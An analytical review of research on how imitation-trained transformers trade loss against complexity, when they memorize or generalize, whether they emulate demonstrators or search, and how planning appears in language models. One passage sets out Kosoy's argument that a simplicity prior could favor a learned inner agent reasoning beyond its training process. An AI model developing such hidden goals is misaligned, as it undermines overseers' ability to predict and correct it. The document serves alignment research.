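The first term is the evidence from the data. $\Delta L(D)$ is the average loss of $G$ minus that of $M$ on the training tasks. It is normally positive because knowing the pool lowers $M$'s loss. The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly the network's loss falls during training. The part of the loss that training can still remove shrinks roughly as $1/N^{\alpha}$, so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. The constant $\gamma$ depends on the initial loss and on training settings such as batch size.

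The second term penalizes complexity. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the description lengths of the two predictors in bits, estimated by compressing their code and any data they need. $K_M$ grows with $D$, since $M$ has to store every task. The exponent $\beta$ converts description length into a penalty for the transformer. With $\beta = 1$, this would be the ordinary simplicity prior.

The network's output is then a mixture, with weight $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on $M$ and the rest on $G$.

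### One case in numbers

In an invented example with $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\Delta L = 0.02$ nats, $G$ takes 10,000 bits to describe and $M$ takes 40,000, or 400 for each of 100 tasks. The complexity penalty is then $\ln 2 \times (200 - 100) = 69.3$, and the loss term is $0.2\sqrt{N}$.

| Training steps | Loss term | Complexity penalty | Log odds $\eta$ | Weight on memorizing |
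|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 69.3 | −49.3 | Almost 0% |
| 100,000 | 63.2 | 69.3 | −6.1 | 0.2% |
| 120,000 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 49% |
| 150,000 | 77.5 | 69.3 | 8.1 | 99.97% |

The transformer generalizes for the first 100,000 steps and then switches to memorizing. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 400 raises $M$ to 160,000 bits and triples the penalty. If the larger pool also halves $\Delta L$, because it covers the range better, the switch comes after 4.3 million steps.

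If the exponent $\beta$ were 1 and the other numbers were unchanged, the first switch would take about 11 billion steps. When Wurgaft and colleagues removed $\beta$ from their formula, it penalized complexity much more than the real transformers did. The earlier calculation about retreats traded description bits for loss bits one for one, and this result is a reason to doubt that exchange rate. If the player's procedure takes 315 bits with the ban and 300 without it, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would reduce the advantage of omitting the ban from 15 bits to 0.43. The initial odds in favor of omitting it would be 1.3 to 1 instead of 32,768 to 1. Nobody has fitted $\beta$ for an imitator of this kind, so the actual size of the reduction is unknown.

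### How well the formula fits

For each combination of setting and network, the researchers trained on 11 pool sizes and fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. They fitted these on 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time and tested on the rest. Over 72 fits, the formula's predictions had a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 with the transformers' outputs in linear regression, a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns, and a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification. The formula's weight on $M$ also correlated at 0.98 or above with a measure, not used in the fitting, of how close each transformer was to $M$ rather than $G$.

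Accounting for so many results with only three fitted numbers is strong evidence that a trade-off between loss and complexity governs behavior in these settings. The evidence for the measure of complexity is weaker. In three classification conditions, compression gave the two predictors about equal complexity when there were few tasks, although the transformers clearly favored memorizing. The researchers got a good fit there by multiplying the code size of $G$ by five. They also had to leave out the start of training, when a transformer resembles neither predictor.

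### Memorization can return

The formula implies that a transformer can generalize early and memorize later without any change in the data. Wurgaft and colleagues observed this at intermediate pool sizes in all three settings. The time until the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, as predicted. For 512 urns, the researchers had to train for 10 million steps with a gradually falling learning rate. At the largest pool sizes, the transformers moved toward memorizing more slowly than the formula predicted.

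Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only brings a transformer closer to the generalizing solution. In their regression runs, transformers that kept generalizing moved closer to both predictors, but often faster toward the memorizing one. They expect such a network to switch to memorizing eventually. Raventós and colleagues had trained small models four times longer and found the same threshold. Both teams could be right if the switch takes longer than anyone has trained. The predicted time to switch approaches infinity when the pool is so varied that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

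More training on the same demonstrators could therefore make an imitator worse at predicting new ones, even while its imitation loss improves. The network would increasingly model a new person's behavior as a blend of the demonstrators in its training data.

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the step that processes each token after attention, from 32 to 512 units, and found that wider networks memorized more. In the fitted formula, $\beta$ fell roughly exponentially as width increased, as if the penalty on complexity were weaker in wider networks. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that giving a small transformer more capacity raised its task-diversity threshold. More capacity can therefore counteract the effect of more varied data.

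### Other accounts of the same switch

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, explain the switch with singular learning theory. Their measure of complexity is the learning coefficient $\lambda$, or half the effective number of parameters. After $n$ examples, the log odds in favor of memorizing are roughly

$$n\,\Delta\ell - \Delta\lambda\,\log n,$$

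where $\Delta\ell$ is how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is and $\Delta\lambda$ is how much higher its learning coefficient is. Here the complexity penalty grows during training, whereas in the formula by Wurgaft and colleagues it stays fixed. In both, the loss term eventually wins.

The two-layer transformers in this study ended up memorizing when the pool had at most 128 tasks and behaving like ridge regression when it had 362 or more. With pools of 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The estimated $\lambda$ of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the pool size where this pattern began. This supports the explanation only qualitatively, because the researchers could measure $\lambda$ for trained networks but not for the ideal predictors.

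Their threshold is around a hundred times lower than the one in the 2023 experiments, although both used tasks with eight weights. The threshold evidently depends on the network and its training as well as on the data, so we can't use it to determine how many demonstrators a language model needs. Carroll and colleagues also don't establish why transformers above the threshold never switched back. The networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference in this respect.

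Two theoretical papers from autumn 2026 use calculations for much simpler networks instead of fitted curves. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two networks, each with one attention layer, on tasks where the response is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. The first network applies a fixed nonlinear transformation before attention, and the second learns one to apply afterward. The fixed version can predict familiar tasks better when the task pool is small and training is long, but the learned version usually reaches a low error with less training.

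The two versions also differ in how many examples they need in the input. If each example has $d$ input numbers, the fixed version needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to recover a component of degree $k$, while the learned version can use all components with on the order of $d$ examples. For $d = 100$ and a quadratic component, that is 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constants. By analogy, an imitator's architecture may strongly affect how much past behavior it needs to identify a demonstrator.

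Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solve the whole course of training exactly for a single layer of simplified attention. Along each direction in parameter space, the parameters approach their final value exponentially, at a rate set by the data. With inputs of 100 numbers there are 10,100 trainable parameters, so 5,000 training examples leave at least 5,100 directions that the data don't affect. Without weight decay, the parameters stay at their random starting values in those directions. Every example in this model has its own task, so the model can't show the effect of adding tasks while the amount of data stays fixed, the comparison that reveals the threshold in the other experiments.

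### What these experiments leave out

Neither $M$ nor $G$ emulates a demonstrator who reasons. An urn doesn't reason, and the response in a regression task is a single weighted sum. These demonstrators have no limits or habits of thought that a network could copy or omit, so the experiments can't show whether more varied training data favors emulation over an idealized planner.

Neither predictor is a search over predictions. $M$ comes closest, since it weights stored tasks by how well they explain the evidence, much as a search over explanations would. But its formula is an average over tasks, and the researchers compared only its outputs with those of transformers. A network could produce the same outputs without listing or comparing any tasks. The trade-off does carry over to imitation. A solution that stores each demonstrator has to store more as their number grows, but a low enough loss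 can still justify the extra storage.

A more direct experiment would use many versions of the game player, each with its own limits, such as never retreating or ignoring the opponent's third reply. Researchers could vary the number of players and the number of positions separately, then test the network on a player whose combination of limits was not in the training data.

### Better than every demonstrator

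A network trained on many demonstrators can outperform all of them, but this doesn't show that it has become an idealized planner. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) found a simpler explanation. It trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict moves in human chess games, using only players rated up to a set limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, but the network with a limit of 1500 did not surpass the players it was trained on.

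The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a network favors its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, the network samples moves with the probabilities it learned. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose beginners find the best move in a position 40% of the time and make each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. An accurate imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it almost always finds the best move, because each mistake is less likely than that move.

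Zhang and colleagues prove that if all demonstrators face the same situations and contribute equally, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 can't do better on average than the best of them. At a low temperature it can, if the majority choice is good enough. Most of the gain in their chess games came from large improvements in a few positions. They suspect that the third network didn't improve because stronger players' moves are less varied. Moves in common positions did become more uniform as the rating limit rose. They say that removing errors in this way is not evidence of new reasoning.

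The vote removes mistakes that differ between players, but not a limit they all share. If no player in the data ever retreats, an accurate imitator gives retreats almost no probability in familiar kinds of position, and lowering the temperature reduces that probability further. Testing for shared limits could therefore distinguish such a network from an idealized planner, even if both play equally well.

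*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds two other ways to surpass the demonstrators. Its simulated experts write about a network of invented facts, and each expert gets some of them wrong. Voting worked well here too. A language model trained on text from 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

Voting fails when most people share the same misconception. But if experts write mainly about what they know, the model can still learn the right answer, because most of the text on a subject comes from people who understand it. In symbols, the best prediction is

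$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \sum_i g(i \mid x)\, f_i(y \mid x),$$

where $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $g(i \mid x)$ is the probability that a text about $x$ comes from expert $i$. With enough experts, the model was almost always right even when each knew only 1% of the facts. This is accurate prediction of who would be writing, and it needs no search. A direct mapping from legal vocabulary to lawyers' answers would do.

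The third way requires combining facts when no single expert knows all of them. If one expert knows which country a person was born in and another knows that country's capital, the model could work out the capital of the person's birth country. Abreu and colleagues expected a preference for simple solutions to help, because a rule for chaining two facts is shorter than a list of every combination. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which facts occur together. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate step raised it above 60%.

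Robotics developers sometimes pursue the same aim more directly. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation methods, describes systems that learn a reward from demonstrations ranked by quality and then train on that reward, occasionally surpassing the best demonstration. Unlike the imitation loss, the ranking provides information about which behavior is better.

The result on combining facts is the closest of these to an idealized solver, because the model correctly answers questions that none of the experts it imitates could have answered. The training data contained no examples of anyone answering such questions, so the loss didn't determine whether the model should answer correctly or reproduce the experts' ignorance. More varied examples of combining facts within one expert's knowledge made correct answers more common. Varied data can therefore teach a model a reusable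 procedure that also works on questions its demonstrators couldn't answer.

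## What does a larger model change?

A larger model has more ways to predict its training data, whereas more varied data give it more to predict. Adding parameters changes several things about the network at once, and some of these changes help it emulate the demonstrator while others help it search for the most accurate prediction.

### Four effects of size

| What a larger model gains | What it helps most | Reason |
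|---|---|---|
| More room for stored patterns | Direct mapping | It can cover rarer situations and more exceptions |
| More layers | Long emulations, repeated search, idealized planning | All three need many steps in sequence |
| Enough capacity for an accurate model of the demonstrator | Emulation | It can include limits and habits that a smaller network has to leave out |
| More general knowledge | Prediction search | It can infer the demonstrator's behavior instead of storing it |

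The first and third effects can work against each other. In the earlier example with 100 families of positions, a direct mapping took 200 bits per family, emulation took 400 bits in total and prediction search took 430. A network with room for 300 bits can store the patterns for one family, but it can't hold the emulation. With 500 bits, it can hold either the emulation or the search and cover every family. With 20,000 bits, it can also hold the complete direct mapping, so limited capacity is no longer a reason to favor emulation. Wurgaft and colleagues found a weaker complexity penalty in wider networks, which also suggests that growth can weaken the case for emulation.

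Larger language models have more layers, but the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) lists 64 layers for Qwen3-32B and 80 for Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. The Llama model can therefore do much more computation in parallel but only 25% more in sequence. This may be one reason why size alone does little for long searches. In the graph search experiments, for example, larger networks did not learn to search more reliably.

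General knowledge also helps both prediction search and emulation. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano points out that an AI that understands the world already has a model of people, which it can quickly repurpose to predict their judgments. A prediction search can use this model to rate candidates, and an emulation can use it just as it can use general knowledge of how beginners play.

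### When a brain fits but is too long to describe

In the comments on Christiano's post, Vanessa Kosoy argued that even a network large enough to represent a person accurately shouldn't be expected to settle on emulation. Her argument assumes that the imitator works roughly like Bayesian inference with a simplicity prior, restricted to hypotheses it has the computing power to run. Such an imitator can usually converge on exact imitation only if its hypotheses include an accurate model of the demonstrator. The networks of 2022 were too small to represent a human demonstrator that accurately. Kosoy added that matching the number of parameters in a brain, by some count, would not be enough, because the network would have to approximate the brain so closely that the remaining errors looked like random noise.

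Kosoy expects growing networks to reach a stage where they can hold an accurate model of the brain, but the model's description is very long, so it has very little prior weight. However, the details of a brain have causes, such as evolution, and a reasoner who understood those causes could infer some of the details instead of storing them.

A complete model of the world, including brains, would in principle allow this inference. Kosoy thought such a model would take too much computation. It would also need "bridge rules", which connect events in the modeled world to the data the imitator receives, and these would lengthen the model's description. Kosoy therefore expected the simplicity prior to favor an agent that reasons about the world in a more sophisticated way than the training process does, and that predicts people as a result.

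Suppose an accurate model of the demonstrator takes 10 billion bits and such an agent takes 1 billion. If the model predicts each word 0.01 bits better than the agent, it makes up the 9-billion-bit difference after 900 billion words. If both predict equally well, the agent keeps its advantage. The argument therefore depends on how much of a person's behavior a compact agent could infer. It might infer from evolution why people tire or fear heights, but not which poems a particular person learned at school. Any accurate imitator has to store such facts or learn them from the person's own text.

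The step from inference to an agent is the weakest part of the argument. Kosoy based it on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly. In this theory, good reasoning about the world can't be fully separated from having goals. That result is theoretical and concerns idealized agents, not trained networks. A network without goals of its own could also infer a person's traits from general knowledge and then run the resulting model.

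Another commenter restated the argument without the theory. A model might learn that people use several reasoning strategies, such as deduction, visual memory and analogy, and then search for the one that best fits the current context. This would be simpler than learning the evolutionary and cultural history that explains why a person uses a particular strategy. Such a model would search over explanations to make its prediction and emulate the strategy it selected.

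Kosoy expected the change to come before an AI succeeded at any task that requires reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of brains from their wider context. Kosoy could not turn this into a concrete milestone, but thought it plausible that the language models of 2022 had not reached it.

### Does size loosen the limit on computation?

One commenter replied that a speed prior is the better guide. Gradient descent has a short description but uses a huge amount of computation, so an agent that out-reasons it during a single pass has to be far more efficient. By the usual estimate, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as processing it once, so training on 10 trillion tokens takes about 30 trillion times the computation of one pass over one token. The commenter argued that there are many simple ways to turn computation into optimization, but few ways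 to get more optimization from the same computation by using a longer description.

Kosoy answered that the agent need not resemble gradient descent and would probably add little to the computation needed to emulate a brain. If the emulation takes 1,000 units of computation and the agent's own reasoning takes 50, the agent adds only 0.07 bits to the Levin cost. Only an extreme penalty on computation would rule the agent out, and Kosoy suspected that such a penalty might also harm generalization or make learning infeasible.

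A third participant objected that ordinary training doesn't select for speed at all. Network size rules out procedures that don't fit, but the main pressure among those that do comes from regularization, such as weight decay, which acts much more like a simplicity prior than a speed prior. The size limit would matter a lot if good solutions barely fit, but this participant thought present networks had plenty of good solutions for training to move between.

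This is the more convincing account of ordinary training, because a network of fixed size gains nothing by leaving computation unused. It also implies that a larger network behaves less as if it had a speed prior, because fewer procedures are too large to fit in it. That alone would favor Kosoy's agent and the idealized planner. But if the complexity penalty also weakens as networks get wider, training puts less pressure on a large network to replace its stored patterns with something more compact.

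An explicit penalty on running time might not restore the limit. Christiano's post describes a model that has to answer quickly and therefore searches internally for a slow policy, because a slow policy is quicker to find. Hubinger's argument about minimal circuits involves the same distinction between a search that takes little computation and a policy that takes little computation.

### Does each stronger model move the transition?

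In the same discussion, Christiano argued that optimization was downstream of imitation in the language models of the time. His evidence was that getting a model to imitate a person solving a problem worked much better than constructing a situation where the model had to solve a hard problem to predict what a person would do. He counted each stronger model that still worked this way as weak evidence that the transition to upstream optimization would come later.

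Suppose the transition is equally likely to come with any of the next ten generations of models, so its expected arrival is generation 5.5. If three generations pass without it, the expected arrival moves to generation 7, but the expected remaining wait falls from 5.5 generations to 4.

Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person is harder than being one. For example, someone can write a list of large numbers and their prime factors by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the rest of the line. He concluded that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as people do.

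Christiano agreed that "predictor" was the better description, but said the loss function alone doesn't settle whether a model's most useful reasoning produces its predictions of people or results from them. He suggested comparing a model's direct forecast of a news story's outcome with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person's step-by-step thinking about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human steps. He expected direct forecasts to be better in some respects, because a model absorbs knowledge about news stories that people lack.

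The comparison is useful but imperfect, because writing out steps also gives a transformer more sequential computation. A fairer version would have the model write the same amount of text in both cases. Even then, better forecasts would not prove that the model was following the steps, since the transformers trained on unrelated A\* records also did better when they wrote them out.

Limited capacity is another argument for emulation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produced it, while predicting a random error would take far more computation than it is worth. A larger model can predict more of the random errors. Christiano expected that, in the limit, models would have almost no use for copying human steps, but he also expected AI to transform the world well before that point.

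### One word ahead

Planning in language models is easier to measure than the transition Christiano described. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to output that word (forward planning) and shapes the words that lead up to it (backward planning). Showing that a probe can read the later word from the model's activity is not enough.

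The study's simplest task uses the articles "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the likely continuation is "an accountant", so the correct article depends on a noun that the model has not written yet. The study tested Qwen-3 models on 458 such descriptions, of which 105 called for "an". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", which is correct for 77% of the descriptions. Accuracy on the "an" cases was higher at 4 billion parameters, higher again at 8 billion, and above 80% at 14 billion.

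The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a second task, models completed statements such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Small models calculated the remaining number correctly but chose the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then examined the models' features. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and strengthened other features that promote "an". When they switched off such planning features in cases the models had answered correctly, the probability of "an" fell. When they multiplied the features by five in cases the models had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. Switching off or boosting the planning features had little effect when the correct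 article was "a", which the models favored anyway.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether "accountant" simply resembles "an" in the model's output stage. When they boosted the planning features but held all other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared, so the planned noun acts largely through intermediate features. The mid-sized models had far fewer active planning features in the "an" cases they got wrong than in those they got right.

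### Little planning across a whole line

Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied them in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words before it. When they inserted features for other words in 25 poems, the line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied.

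The Qwen-3 models showed much less of this. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed its second line about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme made it no easier to reach than the original words did. In most cases, the model seemed to begin the line without having selected a particular ending and to look back for the rhyme only near the end. In a few cases there was local planning. For example, a "night" feature became active in time to produce "in the night".

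Ma and Rui compared 14 models from three families. They replaced a model's activity at one position with activity from a first line that had a different rhyme, then checked whether the second line switched to that rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched when they replaced the activity at every layer.

| Model | Replaced at the last word of line one | Replaced at the line break |
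|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes could read rhyme information at the line break more easily in larger models of all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B clearly used it. Five attention heads carried nearly all of this information from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for that to matter. Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model.

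A low figure at the line break doesn't rule out planning elsewhere. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and could change the rhyme in all of them by altering activity at the last word of the first line. They also removed the first line and the final rhyming word, then had the models complete the text. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words made that rhyme more likely. The effect was present at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size.

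These results appear to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's couplet results, which also came from Qwen-3 models, perhaps partly because the tests differ. Maar and colleagues tested whether the words leading up to a rhyme favor it at all, whereas Hanna and Ameisen compared two sets of words while still pushing the model toward the new rhyme. A strong push could hide a small contribution from the words. Small models probably prepare for a rhyme weakly, and there is clear evidence in only a few models for the stronger form of preparation, in which the model builds the whole line around a particular word.

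### A planned word fits more than one procedure

People also choose words before they say them. A person who writes "an accountant" has usually chosen the noun before writing "an", so a network that emulates the writer would also choose the noun first.

A search for the most accurate prediction would use the same features as emulation. Suppose the search gives "accountant" a probability of 60%, "bookkeeper" 30% and "auditor" 10%. Adding up the nouns that need each article gives "an" 70% and "a" 30%. The "accountant" feature would be active before the article, and switching it off would lower the probability of "an", as in the experiments. The simultaneous "rabbit" and "habit" features don't distinguish search from emulation either, because a poet also considers several rhymes.

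A clue that the writer never had, like the final results at the top of the game player's records, could help distinguish these procedures. An editor might add the title "The Rabbit" to a finished poem, for example. A prediction search should use the title to predict the rhyme, while an emulation has no reason to.

Hanna and Ameisen found that the models used different circuits for different tasks instead of one general planner, which is more informative than the presence of a planned word. They suggest that a model learns to plan where planning lowers the loss most, and that a small model may lack the capacity to learn every case. If so, larger models seem to learn additional specialized mechanisms for looking ahead rather than a general search.

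Imitation training may also reward planning only weakly. During training, the model receives the correct previous words whatever it predicted. If it gives "an" a probability of 23% when planning would have given 90%, its loss on that word is about 2 bits higher. It then receives "an" anyway and can predict "accountant" without further penalty. When a model writes its own text, a wrong article stays in the text. Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own outputs, may put more pressure on it to plan.

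### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Leading models no longer learn by imitation alone. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning after pretraining has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. If such a model searches well for solutions, it may do so because searching earned rewards. Its skill would then be little evidence of what the imitation loss favors. Christiano's rule about stronger models therefore applies most directly to base models, which have been trained only by imitation.

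How much we can learn about that first stage from a later model depends on what reinforcement learning adds. A base model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60%, the model looks far more capable on a single attempt, although the base model could already produce the solution. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes an active debate over whether such training mainly makes existing strategies more likely or can also produce ones that the base model doesn't reach even in many attempts. The debate is hard to settle with pretrained language models because researchers usually can't tell whether a behavior was absent, rare or already in the pretraining data.

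*Select and Improve* supports the first view for mathematical reasoning. It found that the largest gains came from selecting among reasoning patterns the model had learned in pretraining, and that no new patterns emerged. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left most of a model's internal features intact, while further imitation training created many new features and suppressed old ones. But *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, in path planning, models trained by imitation tended to memorize which steps occur together, and that reinforcement learning did better mainly because it explored. By exploring, reinforcement learning can find and reward a route that no demonstrator took, which the imitation loss alone can't do.

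Some of the planning results come from models that were also trained to follow requests, including the instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments. In an appendix, they ran the base versions on the same two agreement tasks. The base models did slightly better on the article task, with higher accuracy on "an" at every size from 1.7 billion parameters up. This is good evidence that imitation is enough for the behavior, although the comparison measured the models' answers and not their planning features. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models, with stronger effects after instruction tuning.

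On the verb task, only the instruction-tuned models learned to choose "is" reliably. The base models could calculate the number of animals but did not use it in time to choose the verb, even at 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the data, because instruction tuning focuses on mathematics and the article task is closer to ordinary pretraining text. Instruction tuning usually includes both further imitation training and reinforcement learning, so either could have caused the improvement.
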